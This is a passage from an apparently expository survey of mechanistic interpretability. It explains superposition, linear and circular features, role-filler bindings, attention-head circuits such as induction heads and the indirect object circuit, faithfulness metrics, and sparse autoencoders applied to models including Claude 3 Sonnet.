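The hypothesis quickly became popular. Lee, Canby and colleagues counted two new papers using the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Most of these papers assumed it was true to justify using linear tools. Their survey distinguishes a strong version, that networks represent all features as directions, from a weak one, that they represent some features this way. A single counterexample is enough to refute the strong version. The weak version is so easy to satisfy that Lee and colleagues question whether it is a hypothesis.

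Whether a feature looks linear can also depend on how the researcher defines it, so a failed linear probe may mean only that the researcher chose the wrong definition. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a network that had learned the board game Othello. Probes for "black" and "white" pieces were right only 62 to 75 percent of the time, but probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99 percent, because the network represented the board relative to the player whose turn it was.

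### Superposition in a small network

The formula for $h$ does not limit the number of features to the number of dimensions. A space with $m$ dimensions has at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $m$. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. Several researchers had suggested it earlier, and Elhage and colleagues set out to produce it in a network small enough to understand fully.

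Their network receives a list $x$ of $n$ made-up features, squeezes it into $m < n$ hidden coordinates, and tries to rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$. Each feature is 0 with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by an importance $I_i$:

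$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

A case with three features and two hidden coordinates shows how this can work. Let the columns of $W$ be $(1, 0)$, $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, three arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another, and set $b$ to zero. The dot product of each arrow with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is $-\tfrac12$, so

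$$W^{\top}W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Features present | Hidden coordinates $h$ | Before ReLU | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$ | $(1, 0, 0)$ |
| 2 | $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ | $(-\tfrac12, 1, -\tfrac12)$ | $(0, 1, 0)$ |
| 3 | $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ | $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac12, 1)$ | $(0, 0, 1)$ |
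| 1 and 2 | $(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ | $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, -1)$ | $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$ |
| All three | $(0, 0)$ | $(0, 0, 0)$ | $(0, 0, 0)$ |

When only one feature is present, the network recovers it exactly, because its interference with the other two is negative and ReLU removes it. When features 1 and 2 are both present, each weakens the other and comes out at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel out.

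The first hidden coordinate is $x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2 - \tfrac12 x_3$, so it responds to all three features and would look polysemantic to anyone who inspected it alone. Yet each feature has its own direction, which someone who knew $W$ could find from it.

### Sparsity and importance

The value of this arrangement depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each of the three features is independently present with probability $p$, always at strength 1, and all are equally important. The alternative is to give features 1 and 2 a coordinate each and ignore feature 3, which produces an error of 1 whenever feature 3 is present, or $p$ on average. The three arrows produce an error of $\tfrac12$ when exactly two features are present and 3 when all three are, which averages $\tfrac32 p^2 + \tfrac32 p^3$. At $p = 0.1$, the average error is 0.0165 for the arrows and 0.1 for the alternative.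 At $p = 0.9$, it is about 2.3 for the arrows and 0.9 for the alternative.

Importance also matters. With $p = 0.1$, ignoring feature 3 is better than storing it if it is less than about 12 percent as important as the other two, because storing it would interfere with those more important features.

Elhage and colleagues found the same trade-off in networks that learned $W$ in training. They gave one network five features of decreasing importance and two hidden coordinates. When the features were always present, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80 percent sparsity it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent it stored all five as a pentagon. In simpler cases, with one more feature than hidden coordinates, the best arrangement changed abruptly as sparsity and importance varied.

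The nonlinearity is essential. Without ReLU, the network behaves as if it were minimising roughly

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1 - \lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2$$

The first term rewards storing a feature and the second penalises every overlap between directions, positive or negative, so storing more features than there are dimensions never helps. With ReLU, negative overlaps cause no error when only one feature is present, and a negative bias $b$ can also remove the error from small positive overlaps.

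### What the theory explained and what it assumed

Superposition could explain the cat and car neuron. If a network has more useful features than neurons, some neurons must respond to several features, and features that rarely occur together can share a neuron with little interference. Polysemantic neurons could therefore be common even in layers with a privileged basis, because fitting in more features makes it harder to align them with neurons. If the theory is right, researchers should look for directions, and sparsity should help to find them. Sparse autoencoders are based on this reasoning.

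But superposition isn't the only way to get a polysemantic neuron. In the earlier example of animal and cooking words, a coordinate responded to both topics although there were two topics and two dimensions, so nothing was in superposition. A neuron may also respond to a mixture because the computation needs one. A network can multiply $x$ by $y$ by computing

$$xy = \tfrac14(x + y)^2 - \tfrac14(x - y)^2$$

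and a neuron that helps with the first term will respond to $x$ and $y$ alike.

Elhage and colleagues also built the answer into the small network by creating its features, making them sparse and independent, and training it to store as many as it could. Nobody has a list of the features in a real network, and they could not settle on a definition of a feature. They used a working definition, a property of the input to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, but admitted it is slightly circular. They called it "very unclear" how far the results apply to real networks, and in 2026 other researchers challenged the theory more directly.

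In 2026, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proved that a layer can hold a number of features exponential in its number of neurons, even if later layers can read them only linearly. This strengthens the case that layers have enough room for superposition at scale, but it doesn't show how much of that room a trained model uses.

### Sparse probing of language models

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for superposition in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained probes to detect features from at most $k$ neurons. A probe with $k = 1$ should work well if the feature has its own neuron, but if the feature is spread over several polysemantic neurons, the probe should improve as $k$ grows. They tested more than 100 features, including parts of speech, programming languages and facts about people.

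In early layers, many neurons responded to many unrelated phrases, and a few neurons together could identify a phrase such as "social security" much better than any one of them. In middle layers, the team found single neurons that seemed to respond only to a broader context, such as French text or Python code. On average, features used fewer neurons in larger models, but individual features varied. Some gained a neuron of their own as models grew, while others split into finer features.

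This pattern fits the theory, which predicts that a network gives its most important features their own dimensions and makes the rest share. The first quarter of the MLP layers also tended to combine large input weights with negative biases, as the small networks did when they used superposition. That evidence is indirect, since it relies on the assumption that superposition would produce the same combination in real networks.

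The results also depend on what the researchers chose to probe for. If the examples are politicians' names and random words, for instance, a neuron for people in general will look like a neuron for politicians. Gurnee and colleagues did not claim that any neuron had exactly one meaning, because nobody can check every input that might activate it.

### Circles and curves

A direction has only one coordinate, so it fits some concepts poorly. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) questioned whether directions were the fundamental unit. In a nonlinear network, making all the activations larger can switch later neurons on or off, whereas it should strengthen the same features if the direction of the activations alone determined their meaning.

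The days of the week are a clearer case. Suppose they lie on a circle in a plane, with day $\alpha$ at

$$\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right)$$

If Monday is at angle zero, Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, so a model needs the second coordinate to tell them apart. Adding two days to any day rotates its position by the same angle.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping similar directions from sparse autoencoders. They call a feature irreducible, meaning that it needs several dimensions, if no rotation splits it into independent parts, as a location splits into latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, such as features for different breeds of dog.

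They then tested whether models use the circles. Given prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right. They moved the activations from one day's place on the circle to another's and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector did. When they tried points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the angle. GPT-2 also had the circles but got only 8 of the 49 day questions right, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

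Engels and colleagues found few other readable features of this kind, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them. Their definition of irreducibility is purely statistical, so the evidence that the model uses the circles in its computation comes from the interventions.

The circles contradict the idea that every feature is a single direction. They don't contradict linearity in a broader sense, because each circle lies in a plane, and a network can add planes together just as it adds directions. Engels and colleagues accordingly replace each direction in the sum with a small subspace:

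$$h = \sum_i V_i f_i$$

where $f_i$ is now a short list of numbers and the matrix $V_i$ places it in activation space. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists a more serious exception, small recurrent networks that store the positions of tokens in concentric shells, like the layers of an onion. There, length carries information that direction alone does not.

Curves also cause problems when steering a model by adding a vector. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studies activations that encode a language model's estimate of a bell-shaped distribution of numbers. As the mean of the distribution changes, the activations move along a curve. When the researchers pushed the activations in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards one of 700, the distribution had become much too wide by the time its mean reached 500. Moving the activations along the curve instead preserved the distribution's shape.

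*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) extends this to surfaces with two coordinates. In its experiments, words stand for places on a grid or similar graph, and a model has to learn the graph from a walk in the prompt. Moving the activations along one coordinate of the surface changed one aspect of the place and had little effect on the other. In such cases, a straight direction is at best a local approximation to the unit that controls behaviour.

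### Roles and fillers

A sum of feature vectors also loses order. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) gives the example of a duck sitting on a capybara. If the representation is just the "duck" vector plus the "capybara" vector, it is the same when the capybara sits on the duck. A network could avoid this by transforming the vectors before adding them, as in $Ax + By$, where the matrices $A$ and $B$ mark the two positions. But each concept would then have a different vector for each position, and a researcher might mistake these vectors for separate features.

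Paul Smolensky, who had argued in 1988 that concepts correspond to patterns over many units, proposed a more systematic solution in 1990. It treats a structure as a set of fillers, such as words, each bound to a role, such as subject or object. Let "cats" be $(1, 0)$ and "dogs" $(0, 1)$, and let "subject" be $(1, 0)$ and "object" $(0, 1)$. To bind a filler to a role, multiply every entry of one by every entry of the other, which gives a small matrix. Leaving out the verb, we get

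$$\text{cats chase dogs} \rightarrow \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{dogs chase cats} \rightarrow \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The words are the same, but the representations differ. In general, with fillers $f_i$, roles $r_i$, and a linear map $M$ and constant $b$ that fit the result into the network's own space,

$$h = M\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

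In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky (2026), tested whether ordinary networks arrive at this format by themselves. They fitted the equation to the activations of GPT-OSS-20b, a language model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. They then replaced the model's activations for the problem at every layer with the equation's values. With roles chosen to suit each task, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original model's.

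They also edited single pairs of a word and its role. For the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the product of "polite" and its role as an adjective of the object, then added the product of "polite" and the corresponding role for the subject. The model usually answered as if the economists were polite. Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90 percent.

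One could still describe each product as an ordinary direction, with one vector for "cats as subject" and another for "cats as object". To test whether such vectors are unrelated, McCoy and colleagues left some pairs out when they fitted the equation to small networks and to the vectors that language models compute for full stops. If the vectors were unrelated, the equation could not predict the missing ones. In most cases it predicted them far better than chance, which suggests that the networks build the pairs from reusable parts. The experiments do not show how the networks do this, and the researchers had to propose the roles in advance.

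Older results also fit this account, so they can't settle the matter. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) derives word-vector analogies, linear probes, sparse autoencoders and activation patching from the role and filler equation. The derived versions perform about as well as the standard ones.

Direct interventions also gave a negative result in *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026), which studies the "verbalizable workspace", a part of the activations that holds only 6 to 7 percent of their variance but strongly affects which concepts a model uses. The interventions gave no sign that the model used bindings in the workspace to assign roles, although pushing along the same directions shifted two of three models' outputs about roles. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt had earlier recovered such bindings from the full residual stream, so the bindings may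 lie mostly outside the workspace.

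## Attention heads and the circuits they form, 2021 to 2023

In 2021, researchers trying to explain language models could make little sense of most neurons and had no established way to list a model's directions. Many of them turned to attention heads. In Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) said they focused on heads because they had made much more early progress with them than with MLP neurons. They studied small transformers without MLPs and called this omission a major weakness, because MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

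There are also far fewer heads than neurons. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons but only 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, so a researcher can ablate every head in turn. The heads' effects are easy to separate because each head adds its own term to the residual stream. Programmers usually concatenate the outputs of a layer's heads and multiply the combined vector by a matrix, but multiplying each head's output by its own block of that matrix and adding the products gives the same result. A researcher can therefore measure how much one head's term raises the logit of a particular token, which is the score the model computes for that token before converting the scores into probabilities.

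### Where a head attends and what it copies

The computation in a head has two parts. If $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$, then, leaving out normalisation and a constant that scales the scores,

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\big(x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j\big), \qquad h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ produce the queries, keys and values, and $W_O$ maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. The query-key part, $W_Q^{\top} W_K$, scores every pair of positions to determine where the head attends. The output-value part, $W_O W_V$, determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to.

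In a model with one layer and no MLPs, both parts of an attention head can be written as tables over tokens. One table shows how strongly each token attends to each earlier token, and the other shows which next tokens become more likely when a token is attended to. In one such model, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied, meaning that attending to a token made the same token more likely to come next.

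The split also explains some mistakes. Suppose a head attends from "in" and "at" back to "keep", and raises "mind" and "bay" whenever it attends to "keep". It then makes "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" more likely, but also "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors.

### How two heads complete a pattern

With two layers, a head can use what an earlier head wrote. The best-known result is the induction head, which completes "A B ... A" with "B". Take the text "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", where "Durs" is A and "ley" is B:

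1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about that token. The stream at "ley" now contains the information that "Durs" came just before.
2. In the second layer, at the final "Durs", the induction head computes a query from the current token.
3. The key at "ley" includes the information about "Durs" from step 1, so it matches the query, and the head attends to "ley".
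4. The output-value part copies "ley", which raises its logit as the next token.

Let $W^{p}_{OV}$ be the output-value matrix of the previous-token head. After the first layer, the stream at position $j$ is roughly $x_j + W^{p}_{OV}\,x_{j-1}$, so the induction head's score is about

$$x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\,\big(x_j + W^{p}_{OV}\, x_{j-1}\big)$$

The second term is large when the token before position $j$ is the same as the token at position $i$. The mechanism also works on random token sequences the model has never seen, so it doesn't depend on a memorised list of common phrases.

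The term "induction head" refers only to the second head, but the behaviour needs both. It can also involve more than these two. Elhage and colleagues later corrected a software error in one of their diagrams and found that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, asked whether induction heads explain why language models predict better as a text goes on. They followed 34 transformers through training and ablated heads more than 50,000 times. Because the weights of larger models were too complicated to read directly, the team defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed in a short window early in training, and most of the improvement from longer context appeared in the same window.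 When the team changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed to match. Ablations gave strong evidence that induction heads cause most of the improvement in small models without MLPs, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied a natural-language task in GPT-2 small, an ordinary model with MLPs. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. On 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3 percent of the time, and the correct name's logit was 3.56 higher on average. Researchers still use the task as a test case, for instance in *Reading Task Failure Off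 the Activations* (2026).

Ordinary activation patching replaces a head's output for everything that comes after it, which mixes its direct effect on the answer with its effects through other heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate them:

1. Run the model on the original sentence, and on a version with three unrelated names.
2. Choose a head and a target, such as the final logits or the queries of a later head.
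3. Rerun the original sentence, but on the direct routes from the head to the target, use the head's output from the other version. Routes through other heads keep their original values.
4. Recompute everything after the target and measure the change in the logit difference.

They began with the final logits as the target, found the heads that affected them directly, made those heads the next target, and so worked back towards the input. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

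| Class | Heads | Role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next token |
| Duplicate token heads and induction heads | 7 | At the second "John", signal that the name is a repeat and where it first occurred |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Pass this on to the end of the sentence, so that later heads attend less to "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
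| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Attend to the same name and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy the name when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues checked each role separately. To test the name movers, for example, they applied each head's output-value matrix to the vectors for various names. The input name was among the five most likely tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

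They then tested the whole circuit, leaving the MLPs intact throughout. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when everything else outside the circuit $C$ is mean-ablated, using averages from the three-name sentences.

To measure faithfulness, they compared $F(C)$ with the full model's 3.56. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 percent of the model's performance. A simpler circuit without backup or negative heads had a gap of only 0.1, which shows that an incomplete circuit can easily pass this test.

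Their completeness test is stricter. If a model has two parallel routes to the answer, either route alone may be faithful. They therefore required that for every subset $K$ of the circuit,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, meaning that the circuit and the full model $M$ should respond alike when both lose the same heads. The completeness score defined earlier covers only the case in which $K$ is the whole circuit. The gap was small when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, but a search for bad cases found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference. The circuit therefore failed this test. The sets usually mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious meaning.

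To test minimality, they looked for a set $K$ for each head such that removing both the head and $K$ made a noticeable difference compared with removing $K$ alone. Every head passed, but for some the difference was only about 1 percent of the original.

The circuit also suggested a way to make the model fail. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Adding "Mary had a good day" to a text that already repeated John's name raised the error rate from 0.7 to 23 percent, while adding another mention of John lowered it to 0.4 percent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that one could have thought of this trick without the circuit, but the result supports their account of how the model solves the task.

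### Automated search

Finding that circuit took a lot of manual work. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) describe the usual procedure. Researchers choose a behaviour, with prompts and a metric, then choose the nodes, such as heads or neurons, and finally patch repeatedly to remove whatever is unnecessary. Their algorithm, ACDC, automates the last step.

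ACDC starts with the graph $G$ of all nodes and connections and visits the nodes from the output back to the input. At each node, it tries out every incoming connection by replacing what flows along it with the activation from a corrupted prompt. It removes the connection for good if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

where $H$ is the circuit so far, $H_{\text{new}}$ is the circuit without this connection, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far a circuit's predictions are from the full model's. A higher threshold $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit.

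One test of ACDC used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's about 32,000 connections. Other researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and these connections covered all five types of component in their circuit. On the indirect object task, however, ACDC found the negative heads only with a very low threshold, and its results depended heavily on the choice of metric and corrupted prompts.

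### What a circuit adds

Explaining how a model answers a question takes more than a list of labelled heads. A circuit also specifies what the parts pass to one another, and researchers can test this by removing everything else. But researchers still have to choose the nodes, which were features in the vision circuits of 2020 and heads in the work of Wang and colleagues. In the procedure Conmy and colleagues describe, researchers choose the nodes before the search begins, so they can't learn from the search whether a different kind of node would have been better.

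The choice also affects what a circuit leaves unexplained. GPT-2 small could still do the indirect object task when Wang and colleagues ablated any single MLP after the first, but not when they ablated all of those MLPs together. The later MLPs are evidently necessary as a group, but a circuit made only of heads does not explain what they contribute to the task.

### Several jobs per head and several heads per job

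A head is a unit large enough to carry several unrelated pieces of information. In GPT-2 small, it can copy 64 numbers from one position to another. One head can also serve more than one purpose. Induction heads predict the next token on repeated text, but in the indirect object circuit, later heads use the induction heads' output to locate the first "John".

A head that seems to do several jobs may also be doing one job that researchers have described too narrowly. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of the negative name movers on ordinary web text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more probable. When the team removed everything the head does except this suppression, 76.9 percent of its effect on the model's predictions remained. The head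 had seemed specific to names only because every prompt in the earlier study was about names. At least some heads, then, have one main role, though finding it may require a much wider range of text.

One function can also be spread over several heads. The three name movers do much the same thing, and every class in the circuit has more than one member. Elhage and colleagues argued that when one head copies what another has moved, the pair behaves more like a single unit, which they called a virtual attention head. These pairs contributed little in their two-layer model, but the researchers expected such pairs to matter more in larger models. As described earlier, small transformers can also learn to carry out a step through the sum of many heads rather than in any single head. These findings are reasons to doubt that the head is the right unit, and later methods that divide up the attention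 weights allow one part to extend across several heads.

### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because the backup heads took over. They suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards redundancy. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed that this kind of compensation can occur without dropout. They ablated whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without it. When they ablated middle layers, changes in later layers made up for about 70 percent of the drop in the logit.

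Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single heads in several families of models on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up for the other 0.3. The amount of compensation varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

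Much of this repair comes from sources other than spare heads. Removing a head's output often makes the residual stream vector shorter. The final normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this could account for about 30 percent of the repair. Some MLP neurons normally cancel part of what earlier heads wrote, and they cancel less when those heads write less. Similarly, the negative heads have little to suppress without the name movers, and McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 percent of the repair on the indirect object task to the negative heads. Since whole layers, single neurons and normalisation are all involved, replacing heads with another kind of node wouldn't make ablation a reliable measure of importance.

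### Scores that depend on the ablation

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) remeasured the faithfulness of the indirect object circuit in several ways. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the median faithfulness score was well above 100 percent. Scores fell when they replaced activations with those from another prompt instead of an average, and when they ablated heads at every token position instead of only at the positions where the circuit did not include them.

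Even the order of averaging affects the score. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives $4/4.5$, or 89 percent. Averaging the two percentages, 75 and 200, gives 137.5 percent. On the real circuit, averaging percentages also gave much higher scores, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Large errors in opposite directions can also cancel, so the average can be near 100 percent even when the circuit matches the model poorly on individual prompts.

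Some of these choices have a right answer, since a circuit made of connections should be tested on its connections. Others depend on what the researcher wants to explain. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer, built by hand to compute what share of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection has to be in the circuit, but replacing the activation with one from another prompt preserves it, so the connection can be left out. Which circuit is correct depends on whether the researcher counts working out the position as part of the task. Conmy and colleagues had compared ACDC's results, which used activations from other prompts, with a circuit defined by zero ablation. When both used the same kind of ablation, ACDC recovered the circuit perfectly.

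That argument also applies to units other than heads. Circuits of learned features get strange scores too. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports faithfulness as low as 0.07 for one circuit and as high as 3.48 for another, where 1 would match the full model. The low score probably means that the circuit needed many more features. A smaller unit might fix the problem of heads that have several functions, but researchers would still have to decide what counts as the task and what to substitute for the parts they remove.

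## Sparse autoencoder latents, 2023 to 2026

If superposition is right, a layer's activations are sums of a few directions with one meaning each, even where its neurons and heads seem to have several functions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network trained to find these directions from the activations alone. From 2023, much of the field used SAE latents as its unit of analysis. By October 2026, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) had surveyed 138 studies of SAEs in language processing.

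### Encoder, decoder and loss

The idea has roots in the study of vision. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that they could explain the responses of simple cells in the visual cortex by assuming that the brain describes each image with a few active elements from a long list. An SAE describes a vector of activations $h$ in the same way. Its encoder turns $h$ into a list of latents $f$, usually much longer than $h$, and its decoder rebuilds $h$ from the list:

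$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(h - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d$$

Column $i$ of $W_d$ is the direction of latent $i$. The reconstruction is therefore a constant plus a weighted sum of directions, which is the form that the linear representation hypothesis gives to activations. Training minimises

$$L = \lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

averaged over many activations. The first term punishes errors. The second, called an L1 penalty, punishes the total size of the latents and so pushes most of them to zero. The researcher chooses $\lambda$, which sets the balance between the two.

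Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, a paper from Anthropic, trained their SAEs as follows:

1. Run the language model on 40 million passages of text and save the MLP activations at 250 tokens from each. This gives 10 billion vectors. Shuffle them.
2. Take a batch of 8,192 vectors, compute the latents and the reconstructions, and adjust the SAE's weights slightly to lower the loss.
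3. Keep every column of $W_d$ at length 1. Otherwise the SAE could shrink its latents and lengthen its directions to match, which would lower the penalty without making anything sparser.
4. Repeat for a million steps. At four points early in training, find the latents that have not fired for 12,500 steps, and point each one at an input that the SAE rebuilds badly.

None of these steps uses labels or information about what the language model later does with the activations, so a latent's effect on the model's output is a fairly independent check on the latent's meaning.

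### A one-layer model with 512 neurons

Anthropic had earlier tried to build networks whose neurons were easier to interpret, such as the SoLU models. Bricken and colleagues gave up on this approach when they found that neurons could stay polysemantic even if only one was active at a time. Suppose a text always has exactly one of four equally common features, each followed by its own token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly but can only give each of the other three tokens a probability of 1/3 the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires for two of the features, the model always narrows the next token to two equally likely options, and the loss is only $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives better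 predictions, even though there is no superposition.

"Towards Monosemanticity" (2023) looked for features in a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons after it had been trained, without changing the transformer itself. The paper trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on the transformer's MLP activations and examined one with 4,096 latents most closely.

One of its latents responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13 percent of the training text but 81 percent of the tokens on which this latent is active, and 98 percent of those on which it is strongly active. Removing the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No neuron matches the latent, and the one that tracks it most closely responds to a mixture of languages other than English.

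The team had picked this latent because it was easy to check. To assess typical latents, one author scored a sample of 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The scores covered the whole range of activation, which avoids a weakness of the earlier SoLU test. The median score was 12 out of 14 for latents and 0 for neurons. In a second test, a language model used each unit's label to judge which tokens the unit made more likely. It was right 74 percent of the time for latents and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The latents also recurred more reliably in a second transformer trained from different random weights. The median correlation between a latent and its closest counterpart in the second transformer was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

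Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked on the same idea in parallel, using the residual streams of two small open models from the Pythia family. They scored labels with OpenAI's method and compared latents with individual coordinates, random directions, and the axes found by two older statistical techniques, principal and independent component analysis. In early layers the latents scored far higher than all of these, but the advantage shrank with depth and had almost disappeared by the last layer. When they patched activations in a later layer of the larger model on the indirect object task, changing the model's answer by a given amount took fewer latents than principal components, so the latents located the behaviour more precisely.

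In 2024 Liv Gorton applied SAEs to the early layers of InceptionV1, the best-studied vision model, and found additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the range of orientations known from single neurons. She also split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts. The earlier work had found real units, but it had missed some related ones because it searched only individual neurons.

### Claude 3 Sonnet

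In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic scaled the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model in commercial use. Their largest SAE had about 34 million latents and was applied to the residual stream in the middle of the network. The latents included ones for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in computer code and sycophantic praise. Many responded to the same concept in several languages, and in images as well as text.

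The team tested latents by steering, which means setting a latent to a chosen value $f_i'$ while the model runs. To avoid disturbing the part of the activations that the SAE fails to rebuild, researchers usually add only the change:

$$h' = h + (f_i' - f_i)\,d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's direction. Asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street, the model normally answered that one should walk. With a latent for transit infrastructure at five times its usual maximum, it advised walking across the bridge.

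In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated these experiments with public SAEs for Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. They could extract latents and steer with them, but the results depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the intervention and the context, and they had trouble distinguishing latents on similar themes. Their findings suggest that a few striking examples are a poor guide to how steering works in general, but can't refute the results on Claude, because the model and SAEs were different.

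### How the penalty shapes the dictionary

An SAE's dictionary is the set of directions it learns. The small network that stores three features as three arrows at 120 degrees shows why a dictionary need not match the features in the network. Suppose we train an SAE on the network's two hidden coordinates, and each feature is either absent or present at strength 1. Three latents, one for each arrow, can rebuild any feature that occurs alone, with a penalty of $\lambda$. When features 1 and 2 occur together, the activation is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, which also has length 1. The SAE can rebuild it exactly by setting latents 1 and 2 to 1, with a penalty of $2\lambda$. If the SAE has a fourth latent that points along this activation, it can use that latent alone, with a penalty of only $\lambda$.

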